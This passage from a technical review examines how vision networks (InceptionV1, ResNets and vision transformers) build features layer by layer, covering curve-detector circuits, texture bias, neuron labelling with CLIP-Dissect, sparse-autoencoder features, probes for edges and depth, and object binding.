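The Circuits project, a series of articles mostly by researchers at OpenAI, addressed those lower links. It concentrated on InceptionV1, a CNN that other papers call GoogLeNet. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) argue that one can read meaningful algorithms from this network's weights. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of neurons in the previous layer and sets negative results to zero. The weight of a connection times the earlier neuron's activation gives that neuron's contribution to the sum. (In some layers they had to multiply two sets of weights together and ignore a nonlinear step between them.)

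Their best-documented example starts with contrast detectors and ends with curve detectors. The first layer of InceptionV1 consists mostly of colour-contrast detectors and Gabor filters, which respond to a boundary between light and dark at one orientation and position. The next layer combines filters that are negatives of each other, so its units respond to an edge whichever side is darker. In the third layer, about a quarter of the units respond to lines, and a few respond to very small curves made of short edge segments. Larger curve detectors appear in the fourth layer. In the fifth layer, called mixed3b, ten neurons respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each at its own orientation.

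The weights between an early curve detector and a later one with the same orientation form a 5 by 5 grid. The positive weights lie along a curve, with small negative values or zeros around them. The later neuron thus adds up evidence that a short piece of curve runs in the right direction at each point of the longer one. Early detectors with the opposite orientation have negative weights all along the curve, so they suppress the later neuron.

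The article *Curve Detectors* tests whether the ten neurons respond to curves. Drawings of curves activated them by up to 24 standard deviations above their average, and changes in colour or brightness made little difference. One of the researchers also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the activations. For the neuron he studied, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its average activation. The article attributes the rest to noise and to subtle curves he had missed. This is plausible, because a visualisation of what had activated the neuron revealed faint curves in many of the remaining pictures. However, tiny changes in a drawn curve could shift the neurons' activation dramatically.

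In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested their account of how curve neurons work by setting a network's weights by hand, using only the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1. The resulting curve neurons responded much like the learned ones across a range of radii and orientations. So combining edges and lines in the proposed way is enough to detect curves, and InceptionV1's weights contain connections of this kind. Researchers later traced curve features in vision transformers too.

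The example also shows that stepwise build-up and repeated refinement can be hard to tell apart. InceptionV1 has curve neurons in four successive layers. Those in the third and fourth layers also respond weakly to curves facing the opposite way, but those in mixed3b do not. The step from edges to curves creates a new feature, which later layers mostly refine.

The car detector, a neuron in the later layer mixed4c, is a better example of integration. Its weights connect it to window detectors in the upper part of its kernel and to wheel detectors in the lower part, so wheels above windows would not activate it in the same way. Without the neuron's bias, though, we can't tell from this description whether it computes a conjunction or a sum.

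Olah and colleagues trace how a network detects dog heads across four layers. Over three of them, separate sets of neurons detect heads facing left and heads facing right, and each set inhibits the other. Later neurons combine the two and respond to a head facing either way. The researchers were surprised that training had produced something this elaborate, since a network could have responded to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. However, some constituents of heads also influence the later detectors more directly, without passing through the left-facing and right-facing neurons.

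InceptionV1 is a favourable case for finding such chains because it has no residual connections. A neuron in a late layer can use information about an edge only if every layer in between has passed it on in some form. The architecture therefore guarantees that deep neurons depend on shallower ones. The Circuits research found that, in the cases examined, they do so through features a person can name.

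Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make such circuits hard to interpret. In the layer after the car detector, the network spreads its car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. If a neuron that responds to five things connects to another that responds to five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relations.

Sparse autoencoders offered a way around this problem. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained them on the early layers, where *Curve Detectors* had found gaps in the range of orientations that the ten neurons covered. The SAE features included additional curve detectors that filled such gaps. The network had represented those curves in directions that combine several neurons. This supports the original account of a family of curve detectors spanning the orientations, and it also means that counting neurons, as Network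 Dissection does, can miss features.

### Texture and local patches

While this work was under way, other researchers questioned whether CNNs recognise objects by assembling them from parts. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and Michaelis (2018) created images whose shape and texture conflict. Their best-known example has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. ResNet-50, a standard CNN with residual connections, gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9%, followed by "indri", a kind of lemur, at 26.4% and "black swan" at 9.6%. For a picture of elephant skin alone, it gave "Indian elephant" 81.4%. People mostly classify such conflicting images by shape.

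This affects integration more than ordering. A network could identify an elephant from a small patch of wrinkled skin, and its deep "elephant" unit would then detect a sophisticated texture. Network Dissection would still label the unit an object detector, because elephant skin occurs where elephants are. Olah and colleagues acknowledge that people lack clear language for separating an object detector from "a texture detector highly correlated with an object".

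The texture bias comes from the training data as well as the architecture. When Geirhos and Michaelis trained the same ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet with altered textures, it learned to rely on shape. A CNN can therefore represent whole shapes, but it can often classify ordinary photographs without them. Fel and colleagues cite a partial explanation, that a network's preference for a feature depends on both how well the feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it. CNNs may prefer texture because it is easier to extract.

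Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, tested how well a network could classify images without relating distant parts to one another. They modified ResNet-50 so that each feature depended on only a small square of the image, and the network combined the evidence from all squares regardless of their positions. With squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2% of a 224 by 224 image, this "BagNet" included the right label in its top five guesses for 87.6% of ImageNet images. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, about 0.6% of the image, it matched AlexNet, for which Zeiler and Fergus list a top-five accuracy of about 82%.

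Cutting an image into its squares and rearranging them would not change a BagNet's answer, apart from effects at the cuts. A BagNet cannot contain anything like the car detector at the scale of a whole car. Its accuracy therefore shows that a network can classify most ImageNet images without combining distant parts in the right arrangement. Brendel and Bethge go further and suggest that CNNs improved on older methods mostly through better fine-tuning, without a qualitatively different strategy.

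That second step is weaker because two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and the car and dog-head circuits show that an ordinary CNN uses the arrangement of parts. A BagNet can also have a hierarchy inside each square, from edges to an eye or a beak, since a square 33 pixels wide is large enough to contain both. Together, the BagNet and the InceptionV1 circuits suggest that CNNs learn some integration even though they need little of it to do well on the benchmark, but they don't show what share of an ordinary CNN's accuracy comes from it.

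### Simple features that bypass the layers

Residual connections raise a different difficulty, because they allow simple features to reach the end of a network without becoming part of anything. Fel and colleagues studied this in a ResNet50, the same type of CNN that Dorszewski and colleagues later compared with their ViTs. They extracted 10,000 features as directions in its next-to-last layer, grouped them into 150 clusters to inspect them, and measured the complexity of each feature z by how much of the network it takes to compute it:

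K(z) = 1 − (1/n) × (I₁ + I₂ + … + Iₙ)

Here n is the number of layers examined, and Iₗ is the information about z that a linear probe can extract from layer l. This behaves much like the share of the feature's variation that the probe can predict. In an invented example, a probe predicts a "sky" feature with scores of 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1 at four successive layers, giving an average of 0.9 and a complexity of 0.1. A "whiskers" feature with scores of 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.8 has an average of 0.3 and a complexity of 0.7.

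The measure defines complexity by depth, so its scores are less useful than Fel and colleagues' next analysis, which examined where in the network each kind of feature travels.

A residual block adds its output to its input, as a ViT layer does. Simple features tended to bypass the processing inside the blocks through the connection that carries the input forward unchanged, while complex features formed gradually through that processing. A "sky" feature in the next-to-last layer may therefore be little more than a copy of something an early layer computed. It can contribute directly to the class scores alongside complex features, so for that part of the network's decision, simple and complex features are parallel inputs rather than successive stages.

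The bypass result counts against the strongest version of the hierarchy, in which each layer absorbs the previous layer's simple features and replaces them with more complex ones. Complex features could still depend on simple ones, since later blocks can read the features that bypass them. Fel and colleagues think the network may build on the features that become available early, but establishing that would take an ablation in addition to the bypass result.

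### How many units the evidence covers

There is strong evidence that CNNs detect simple concepts in lower layers and more specific ones in higher layers. In the AlexNet trained on places, this evidence comes from 882 units with confirmed descriptions, out of 1,376 in the five convolutional layers. Zhou and colleagues also found more object and scene detectors in the higher layers of VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152. The exceptions are in the middle of the sequence, where textures persist and parts do not clearly appear before objects.

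Detailed evidence that one hidden feature depends on another covers far fewer units. The most thoroughly examined group, the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, makes up 0.1% of InceptionV1's around 10,000 neurons. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* adds fifteen neurons that respond to fine detail on one side and a smooth area on the other, a cue for the edge of an object against a blurred background. The researchers sorted all 1,056 neurons in the first five layers into families and could inspect their strongest connections, but they spent only a few minutes on many of them. Bau and colleagues ablated many more units, including all 512 in one layer of VGG-16, but they measured the effect on the scene label and not on another feature.

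The car detector and the dog-head neurons are clear examples of integration, but these few units were chosen because they were interesting, and there is no estimate of how common such units are. Stepwise build-up is established for short stretches, mainly from contrast through lines to curves, and the dog-head circuit contains shortcuts. None of these circuits runs from contrast to something as specific as one breed of dog, as a circuit for the Granny Smith example would need to.

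Olah and colleagues had, by their own account, only anecdotal evidence that the same circuits recur in other networks. They had seen curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in several architectures, but had not systematically compared the weights that produce them. Five years later, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) still listed a large-scale account of InceptionV1 as future work, and proposed automating the interpretation of its features.

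## What the layers of a vision transformer encode at each depth

A ViT's architecture doesn't guarantee that simple concepts come first, so researchers have to test whether they do in trained networks. Dorszewski and colleagues did this by labelling the neurons at the MLP outputs of a supervised ViT, CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE. Each model has 12 layers, which they number from 1, with 768 of these neurons per layer. The total of 36,864 neurons was too many to label by hand, so they used CLIP-Dissect, an automatic neuron-labelling method developed by Oikarinen and Weng (2023).

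### How CLIP-Dissect names a neuron

CLIP-Dissect uses CLIP to measure how well each word in a list fits each image in a collection, so it doesn't need images in which people have outlined every concept, as Network Dissection does. Dorszewski and colleagues used the 20,000 most common English words and 113,305 images from the ImageNet validation set and the collection behind Network Dissection.

CLIP first converts every image and every word into a vector. The overlap between an image's vector and a word's vector measures how well the two match. The images then pass through the ViT under study, which gives an activation for each neuron and image. Finally, the method looks for the word that best fits the images on which a neuron is most active. For neuron k and word c, the score is

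score = log ∏ [1 + p(D ∈ B) × (p(c | D) − 1)] − λ log p(c)

The product runs over all images D. B is the set of images that activate neuron k most strongly, and p(c | D) is CLIP's estimate of the probability that word c fits image D. An image that certainly belongs to B multiplies the product by p(c | D), while an image outside B multiplies it by 1. The last term favours words that fit few images overall, and λ controls how strongly.

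Suppose B contains two images and λ is 1. CLIP assigns probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 to "green" for these images, and 0.6 and 0.3 to "plant", so the products are 0.20 and 0.18. Over the whole collection, the probability is 0.1 for "green" and 0.2 for "plant". The scores are then log(0.20/0.1) ≈ 0.69 and log(0.18/0.2) ≈ −0.11, so the neuron gets the label "green".

Because CLIP scores whole images, the method is better at naming some simple concepts than others. An early neuron might respond to a corner that fits inside one patch. The images that activate it most could show a window, a book and a road sign. No obvious word describes all three, so the neuron would get a low score or a misleading label. A neuron that responds to green is easier to name, since green can fill an entire image.

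Many neurons have no good label. In a user study by Oikarinen and Weng, about 55–80% of the labels fitted, and 20–30% of the neurons had no simple description. Dorszewski and colleagues therefore kept only neurons that scored above the average for their layer. This left 309–331 of the 768 neurons in a typical layer, depending on the model. The rule keeps a similar number in every layer, which makes the layers easy to compare but hides any layer with fewer interpretable neurons. Dorszewski and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed some concepts, but say they can be sure that the models learned the ones that remain. That seems too confident, since a high score shows only that CLIP finds a common theme in the images.

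### From colours to objects

The remaining neurons carried 1,450 different labels across all models. Dorszewski and colleagues sorted these into categories using Microsoft Copilot and ChatGPT, then corrected the result by hand. In all four ViTs, colours were the largest category in layer 1 and had almost disappeared by layer 12. Textures and materials were most common in the early and middle layers, and in MAE's middle layers they accounted for almost half of the labelled neurons. Objects and living things made up small shares of the early layers but dominated the late ones.

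This supports the ordering claim, but none of the nine categories is for lines, edges or shapes, which should appear in shallow layers under most versions of the hypothesis. We therefore can't tell from the survey whether colour neurons really outnumber edge detectors in layer 1, or whether CLIP-Dissect failed to name the edge detectors.

The survey's labels are single common words such as "elephant", "mushroom" and "violin", so a neuron that responded only to Granny Smiths would at best get a label like "apple", the same as a neuron that responded to every apple. The survey shows a progression from colours to objects, but it does not show whether the object representations then become more specific.

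Dorszewski and colleagues also found that the number of different labels rose from fewer than 100 in the early layers to about twice that in the late ones. In layer 1 of the supervised ViT, 19 neurons had the label "green", whereas a label in the late layers usually belonged to only one or two neurons. They interpret this as later layers encoding a more diverse set of concepts. But part of the increase may come from the English language, since the 1,450 labels include 449 words for objects and machines and only 45 for colours. The 19 "green" neurons might respond to different shades, or to green in different parts of the image, and would still count as one concept.

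Their complexity scores come from a network called ICNet, which rated each neuron's five most activating images, and do not depend on CLIP or the word list. The average score rose with depth in the supervised ViT, CLIP and MAE. But even a late neuron that responded to nothing in particular would raise the average, because ordinary photographs are more complex than pictures of a single colour. The scores are therefore better evidence that early neurons prefer plain images than that late neurons detect complex content.

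DINOv2 did not follow this trend. The complexity of its images peaked in the middle layers, dropped a little, and rose again in the last layer. Neurons for places and activities were also most common in the middle layers. This pattern does not fit a strict ordering from simple to complex content across layers. Poor labelling probably does not explain it, because the labels for DINOv2 matched its images better on average than those for the other ViTs.

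Dorszewski and colleagues also applied the same procedure at five depths of a CNN, ResNet50. Colours again came first, followed by textures and then objects. The CNN had more texture neurons than the ViTs, while the ViTs had more neurons for objects and living things in their middle layers. This fits the earlier evidence that CNNs rely heavily on texture. But they compared one CNN, trained on ImageNet-1k, with the average of four ViTs that each differed from it in training data, training method or both. The difference could come from the training as easily as from the architecture.

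Training affects what the late layers represent. About a quarter of CLIP's late neurons had labels for activities such as fishing or cooking, perhaps because the captions it was trained on often describe what people are doing. When Dorszewski and colleagues trained three of the ViTs further on images of eight kinds of blood cell, the share of neurons for colours and textures rose, while the shares for objects, activities and living things fell. As in the CNNs trained without labels, depth alone does not determine how many object detectors a network has.

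Two earlier studies examined ViT layers using other methods. Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues (2022), in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?*, generated artificial images that activate parts of the network as strongly as possible. In ViTs, this technique tends to give less interpretable results than using real photographs. Vielhaben, Bareeva and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Scalars*, grouped a layer's activation vectors into clusters and treated each cluster as a concept. This requires no word list and doesn't assume that a concept corresponds to a neuron or a direction. According to Dorszewski and colleagues, the early and middle layers had fewer clusters than the last layer, and these clusters did not fit the categories of WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. WordNet categories such as objects and organisms described the last layer's clusters better. The early clusters seemed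 to represent colours and structures, but Vielhaben and colleagues only inspected them and did not count them.

### Human labels for 6,600 features

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* avoids two weaknesses of the neuron survey by using SAE features instead of neurons and people instead of CLIP. The researchers trained TopK SAEs on the residual stream of a supervised ViT, CLIP and DINOv2. For each layer, they chose an SAE that explained more than 85% of the variance and labelled 200 of its features. The total of about 6,600 corresponds to 11 layers per model, numbered 0 to 10. The labelled features are still only a sample, since feature numbers in layer 9 of the supervised ViT run to at least 2,729, which makes 200 features less than 8% of that layer's dictionary.

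Annotators saw the individual patches that activated each feature most, as well as the whole images. Seeing the patches helps in the early layers, where a feature may respond to a single patch regardless of the rest of the image. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) found a similar benefit in a user study of a CNN, in which 38 volunteers rated how interpretable features were with and without a display of the pixels responsible. The display raised the ratings of early features by about half a point on a five-point scale, and one curve feature gained 2.5 points. Labels based only on whole images, like those from CLIP-Dissect, are therefore likely to miss some of what early layers represent.

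The human labels show a similar progression to the neuron labels. In the supervised ViT, colours and lines were common in the early layers, while objects and other high-level concepts became more prominent later. The human labels also include lines, which the neuron survey did not. CLIP and DINOv2 followed similar patterns, so DINOv2 does not stand out here as it did in Dorszewski and colleagues' complexity scores. The two results are compatible because the scores measure the complexity of the images that most activate a neuron, while the human labels record the category of a feature.

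Several early features are tied to the patch grid. One feature in layer 0 responds to L-shaped corners only when they lie within a single patch, even though the layer's attention could combine information across patches. An early ViT layer thus seems to work more locally than its architecture requires. Its local features also differ from those of a CNN, whose filters slide over the image and have no grid of 16-pixel squares. By layer 5, another feature responds to the foreheads of many animals despite large variations in appearance.

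The researchers also tested for curve detectors by drawing curves at different angles inside the patches. Each curve feature in the second layer of the supervised ViT responded to a particular angle, and together the features covered the full range of angles. The early layers of InceptionV1 detect the same simple shapes.

Other features represent where a patch lies. To find them, the researchers measured how much a feature's activity reveals about position:

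I = average over positions of [fₚ log(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) log((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f))]

fₚ is how often the feature is active at position p, and f is how often it is active overall. If a feature is equally active everywhere, fₚ always equals f and I is 0. If it is active on every patch in the left half of the image and on none in the right half, f is 0.5 and I is log 2, or about 0.69. The researchers counted any feature with I above 0.05 as a position detector. In the early layers, these features were active at particular rows, columns or patches, and deeper in the network they became more diffuse. Position detectors don't fit the progression from simple to specific visual concepts, because position is not part of an object's appearance. A network may still need position to represent how an object's parts are arranged.

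The annotators' category definitions limit what the labels can show about intermediate concepts. A "line" or a "shape" has to be visible within a patch. The round outline of an apple that covers fifty patches does not clearly qualify, so a decline in shape features could mean either that the network stops representing shapes or that the shapes it represents have become larger than a patch. The "object" category covers sky, ground, whole dogs and a dog's nose, so an increase in object features with depth doesn't show that deep layers represent whole objects.

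The paper's blind test measured how interpretable the features were, not which categories they belonged to. For each layer, the researchers drew 640 displays at random from features and neurons, without telling the raters which was which. Raters gave each display 1 if they could interpret it, 0.5 for "maybe" and 0 if they could not. Early and late layers scored higher than middle ones. Many middle-layer features seemed to represent abstract content that took effort to recognise, such as the space between two objects or a vanishing point.

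This dip matters for the hypothesis because the intermediate concepts should appear in the middle layers. If the network builds the concept of a Granny Smith from green patches, then a round outline, then a fruit, the outline and the fruit should appear between the colours and the named objects. The middle-layer features may include such steps, along with others that have no everyday name. But the survey is least reliable in these layers, and a reader who sees only the clear early and late labels could easily infer a smoother progression than the features support.

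The display may also have influenced the late labels. It included the class names of the images and an estimate of which classes a feature favours. These are useful clues for a feature that responds to freight cars, but they could lead an annotator to choose an object label for a feature that detects a texture common on freight cars.

The SAEs provide one sign of increasing complexity that doesn't depend on labels. Deeper layers generally needed more active features, or a larger dictionary, for the same reconstruction quality, except the last two, which needed less. The paper suggests that deeper layers encode more complex information. This is plausible, but a layer could also need more features because it represents more things that are equally simple.

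### When edges and distances become readable

Probes don't require researchers to name neurons or features. *From Edges to Depth* uses probes on the patch tokens of a supervised ViT-B/16 to predict whether a patch contains a boundary and how far its contents are from the camera. The boundary labels came from contours that people traced in 500 photographs. A patch counted as positive if a contour that most of them agreed on crossed any of its 256 pixels. The distance labels came from measurements of indoor scenes, averaged over each patch.

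The results below are for linear probes. Layer 0 means the patch tokens before the first layer, and layer 12 means the output of the last layer. The boundary score is average precision, which measures how well the probe ranks boundary patches above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and random guessing would score about 0.34.

| Layer | Boundary score, trained ViT | Boundary score, random weights | Average distance error, trained ViT |
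|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.456 | 0.392 | 112.7 cm |
| 3 | 0.817 | 0.597 | 107.6 cm |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.601 | 87.5 cm |
| 6 | 0.832 | 0.599 | 87.8 cm |
| 8 | 0.803 | 0.599 | 87.5 cm |
| 12 | 0.617 | 0.593 | 99.2 cm |

The column for random weights is a control. An untrained ViT still mixes information between neighbouring patches, and this alone lets a probe reach about 0.60. Training adds about 0.23 at layers 5 and 6. For distance, the random network's error stayed around 110 cm.

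The paper's reported gap between a boundary peak at layer 5 and a distance peak at layer 8 is doubtful, because the distance errors at those two layers are equal. The gap also disappears when the probe is a small MLP, which is more flexible. With that probe, boundaries peak at layers 6–7 and distance at layer 6.

How each measure improves across layers is more informative than its peak. By layer 3, the boundary score had made 96% of its total improvement, while the distance error had made only 20%. By layer 4, the distance error had made 95% of its improvement and was down to 88.7 cm. Boundaries therefore become readable before distance, but the lag may be as short as one layer. This supports an ordering from local to more global properties, but it isn't evidence about specific entities, because boundaries and distances aren't kinds of objects.

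Even a clear gap between two peaks would not show that composition happens in two stages. A linear probe's score depends on how easily a weighted sum can separate the property from everything else in the token. The score may rise because the layer computes the property or because it makes existing information more accessible. It may fall while the information is still present, if new content interferes with it. One property can also peak after another without depending on it. For example, a network could take several layers to estimate distance from perspective and the sizes of familiar objects without ever using the boundary signal.

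The drop at layer 12 illustrates the problem. The probes read the patch tokens, but in this architecture the classifier does not use the patch tokens that layer 12 outputs. Training therefore does not directly reward keeping any information in them, so the drop may have little to do with how the network recognises objects. The paper instead attributes the drop to the last layer discarding spatial information in favour of the class.

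The ablation doesn't establish that the network uses distance either. A linear probe predicts w · h + b from a token h, and the ablation removes the part of h that lies along w:

h′ = h − (h · ŵ)ŵ

Here ŵ is w scaled to length 1. After the removal, w · h′ is exactly 0, so the same probe predicts b for every patch, and its error must increase whether or not the network uses distance. A random direction among 768 dimensions is usually almost perpendicular to w, so removing it barely affects the probe. When the paper tested ten random directions, the changes were below 1% at most of the layers it lists, but about 9% at layer 0. The paper acknowledges that the experiment shows only that the direction matters to the probe, not that the model uses distance for classification. A better test would be to train a new probe after the removal to see whether distance was still readable, or to measure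 the effect on the class scores.

In another experiment, the researcher copied only the distance component from one image's tokens to another's, using 20 pairs of images with very different depths, and measured the effect on probes at later layers. A change at layer 8 kept 76% of its effect at layer 9 and 18% at layer 12, while a change at layer 1 kept only 12% at layer 2. The paper concludes that the network partly recomputes distance at each layer. A simpler possibility is that the probes at different layers read different directions. Even if the residual stream carried the copied component forward unchanged, a later probe would register only the part along its own direction.

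### Simple features near the output

Some simple concepts can persist to the end of the network even when an ordering holds on average. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues found several examples in modified classifiers. They inserted an SAE into each network so that the later layers received only its reconstruction, so the features fully determine the prediction. The networks use B-cos layers, which have no bias terms and let the researchers divide each feature's activation exactly among the image's pixels. They can therefore check which pixels activated a feature they call "bright yellow".

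That feature came from layer 9 of a 10-layer ViT. Other features in that layer responded to dog faces and to the beak of a junco, a small bird. The last layer had features for bathroom tiles as well as for car wheels and the brown fur of Saint Bernards. The researchers also found both "red surface" and "baby faces" in a late layer of a CNN. They selected these examples, so the examples don't show how common simple features are in late layers. B-cos networks also differ from standard ViTs, and some of their features may differ too.

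To measure specificity, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues calculated how widely each feature's activation spreads over the classes:

H = −∑ p(l) log p(l)

Here p(l) is the share of the feature's total activation that comes from images of class l. H is 0 if the feature responds to only one class, and log 1000 ≈ 6.9 if it responds equally to all 1,000. A fox-head feature that covered two classes had a low H, while features for fur and white shirts had higher values. In the CNN, the earlier of two layers had more widely shared features, which fits the idea that features become more specific with depth. The ViT had both specific and widely shared features even in its second-to-last layer.

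Persistent colour features are compatible with Dorszewski and colleagues' survey, in which colour nearly disappeared, because the two studies measured different things. Dorszewski and colleagues labelled the output of each MLP, which is what a layer adds to the residual stream. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues gave their SAEs the whole residual stream vector, including what earlier layers had added. A late layer could add almost no new colour information while the vector still carried a clear "bright yellow" from earlier layers. Fel and colleagues saw simple features bypass later processing in this way in a ResNet.

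Like that bypass, colour features in late layers are evidence against only the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which specific concepts replace the simple ones. A classifier could plausibly keep some of them, since colour helps to distinguish many categories. In one of Parchami-Araghi and colleagues' examples, a yellow feature in an early layer accounts for 4.3% of the score for "school bus".

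### Features found in noise

The noise-trained SAEs in *From Noise to Narrative* raise a different question, about how much a feature's label reveals about the feature. Each SAE had 49,152 features and was trained on one layer's activations as a CLIP model with 32-pixel patches processed 1.3 million images of random pixels. The paper called a feature pure if the class labels of the 16 photographs that activated it most, out of 50,000 from ImageNet, had an average CLIP similarity above 0.75. Many features met this threshold, including some in layer 9 that seemed to represent coherent concepts.

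The result has at least two possible explanations. First, the trained weights shape the network's response to any input, so noise may vary the activations along directions that the network also uses for real objects. Second, deep layers tend to give photographs of the same class similar activations, so an almost arbitrary direction might pick out photographs from only a few classes and look like an object feature. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the SAE features with random directions from the same layer.

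If the second explanation is right, the progression from colours to objects is a property of whole layers, which group images by colour near the input and by category near the output. That would still support the ordering claim, but it would weaken any argument that treats one particular feature as the model's feature for an object. The purity score is also biased against simple concepts, because a feature that responds perfectly to green could select frogs, lizards and cucumbers, whose class labels have little in common.

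In a stricter test, the researchers added a feature's direction to the activations for 32 unrelated images. They counted the feature as steerable if the model's top prediction changed to the feature's label for all 32. Some features passed, particularly in the early and middle layers, so their directions clearly affect the output. This doesn't show that the early layers represent the corresponding objects, because the researchers chose the strength of the added direction from a range of values, and a strong enough change in an early layer may cause later layers to produce a category that the early layer never represented.

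Two rounds of training SAEs on noise, with different random starting points and settings, produced features that overlapped by 35% in the first three layers, 14% at layers 5 and 6, and 25% in the deeper layers. The middle layers had the least reproducible features, and in the residual replacement study people also found middle-layer features the hardest to interpret. SAEs trained on noise are an unusual case, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but both results suggest caution about descriptions of the middle layers.

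Another experiment used SAEs trained on ordinary photographs. The researchers cut images into squares, shuffled the squares, and counted how many features became active. Shuffling increased the number in the middle layers, most of all at layer 6, where images shuffled in 28-pixel squares activated an average of 38 more features than intact images did. The paper interprets this as the model imposing structure on ambiguous input. Part of the increase may come from artificial edges, which shuffling puts inside every patch because the 28-pixel squares don't line up with the 32-pixel patches. But edges alone would probably have their largest effect in the first layers, so the peak at layer 6 suggests that the middle layers also respond to how neighbouring pieces of an image fit together.

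## How patches and attributes are joined into one object

A patch 16 pixels wide rarely shows a whole object. If a Granny Smith apple fills most of a photograph, a typical patch contains some green skin, a stretch of outline or part of the stem. The first linear map only measures how well each patch matches 768 learned filters, so at that point a patch token describes colours and simple patterns within its own patch. For the network to represent the apple, attention has to combine information from several patches, and an MLP has to respond to the combination.

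The composition circuit from the grasshopper example is a conjecture about how this happens. In it, one attention head gathers information from neighbouring patches and a later head moves that information into a single token. The circuit is modelled on induction circuits in language models, where one head adds information about the previous word to a word's token and a later head uses it.

Two separate heads may not be necessary, because an attention head already adds the information it gathers to the token that is attending. Keeping track of where each part was is harder. If a head gives equal weight to the patches on the left and right, it adds the average of their values, which stays the same when the two patches swap places. The network could therefore collect the right parts but lose their arrangement, unless it uses different heads for different directions or includes each patch's position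 in its value.

Evidence for integration can therefore show grouping or conjunction. Grouping means that the network represents patches as belonging to the same object. Conjunction, as before, means that a feature's response to a combination is greater than the sum of its responses to the parts. A network could correctly group the patches of an apple without any feature that requires "green" and "round" together.

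### Class information in the patch tokens

Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, made an early attempt to trace how categories form inside a ViT. The classifier at the end of the network holds one learned vector per class, and it scores each class by the overlap between that vector and the final class token. Vilas and colleagues applied the same vectors to every token at every layer and recorded where the correct class ranked:

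r = 1 − rank / number of classes

Ranks start at 0, so r is 1 if the correct class has the highest score. If "Granny Smith" comes tenth out of 1,000 classes, r is 0.991. This method needs no trained probe, and it detects class information only in the form the classifier uses. A low score in an early layer could therefore mean the information is absent or the layer holds it in another form.

The average score rose with depth for both the patch tokens and the class token. In the last layer, the correct class ranked first for 61% of patch tokens in ViT-B/32, which uses patches 32 pixels wide, and for 67% in ViT-B/16. This is surprising because training never applies the classifier to patch tokens in these models.

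Class information appeared earlier and more strongly in patches that showed the object than in background patches. By the last layer of ViT-B/32, however, the correct class also ranked first for 56% of the background tokens, compared with 72% of the object tokens. When Vilas and colleagues removed the object's patches from the input, the correct class still ranked first for 39% of the background tokens. These tokens must have relied on what usually surrounds the object, so "Granny Smith" can rank first for a token that has not combined any parts of an apple.

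Vilas and colleagues tested whether patches depend on one another by blocking all attention between different patches. The share of patch tokens that ranked the correct class first fell from 60.73% to 0.12%, about chance level for 1,000 classes. Blocking attention from the patches to the class token made no difference, so the patches do not get their class information from there. Blocking attention between patches may have disrupted much more than the joining of parts, since the network never normally operates without that attention. The drop also does not show grouping or conjunction, because the tokens would depend on one another even if each simply added up evidence from the rest of the image.

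Attention pushed tokens towards the correct class from earlier in the network than the MLPs did, in small steps that affected many tokens. The MLPs did so mainly in the layers just before the last one, where their contributions matched particular classes more closely. Each hidden unit of an MLP detects a pattern in a token and adds a fixed vector in response. In layer 11 of ViT-B/32, counting from 1, one such vector raises the scores for wolf spider, garden spider, barn spider and harvestman.

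This fits a process in which attention gathers information and an MLP recognises the result. But Vilas and colleagues analysed only the vectors that the MLP units add, and left the patterns that activate the units to future work. Those patterns would show, for example, whether the spider unit requires thin legs and a round body together or responds to either one.

### Whether two patches belong to the same object

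*Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) provides more direct evidence for grouping. Li, Salehi and colleagues trained probes to predict from two patch tokens whether the patches belonged to the same object. The images came from ADE20K, a collection of scenes with outlines for individual objects.

An ordinary linear probe is poorly suited to this task, because it gives each patch a score and adds the two. Suppose patches of apple A score 2 and patches of apple B score 0. Two patches from A then total 4, two from B total 0, and one from each total 2. No threshold puts the first two cases on one side and the third on the other. Li and colleagues therefore used a quadratic probe, which multiplies the tokens' coordinates:

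P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

Here x and y are the two patch tokens, and W and b are learned. If tokens from apple A have the value +1 along some direction and tokens from apple B have the value −1, the product of two patches' values is +1 when they come from the same apple and −1 when they come from different apples. Attention also compares tokens by multiplying them, so a later layer could in principle use the same information.

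Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so always answering "different" is correct 72.6% of the time. The table gives the best result for each model, with depth running from 0 at the first layer to 1 at the last.

| Model | Depth of best layer | Best accuracy | Gain over baseline (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, Small | 1.00 | 86.7% | 14.1 |
| DINOv2, Base | 0.82 | 87.5% | 14.9 |
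| DINOv2, Large | 0.78 | 90.2% | 17.6 |
| DINOv2, Giant | 0.77 | 88.8% | 16.2 |
| Supervised, Large | 0.39 | 84.2% | 11.6 |
| CLIP, Large | 0.65 | 82.9% | 10.3 |
| MAE, Large | 0.13 | 76.3% | 3.7 |

MAE's weak result suggests that the architecture alone does not produce grouping. However, the models differ in training data as well as training method, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the method. Li and colleagues also resized the images so that every model divided them into the same patches as DINOv2, which may have put the other models at a disadvantage.

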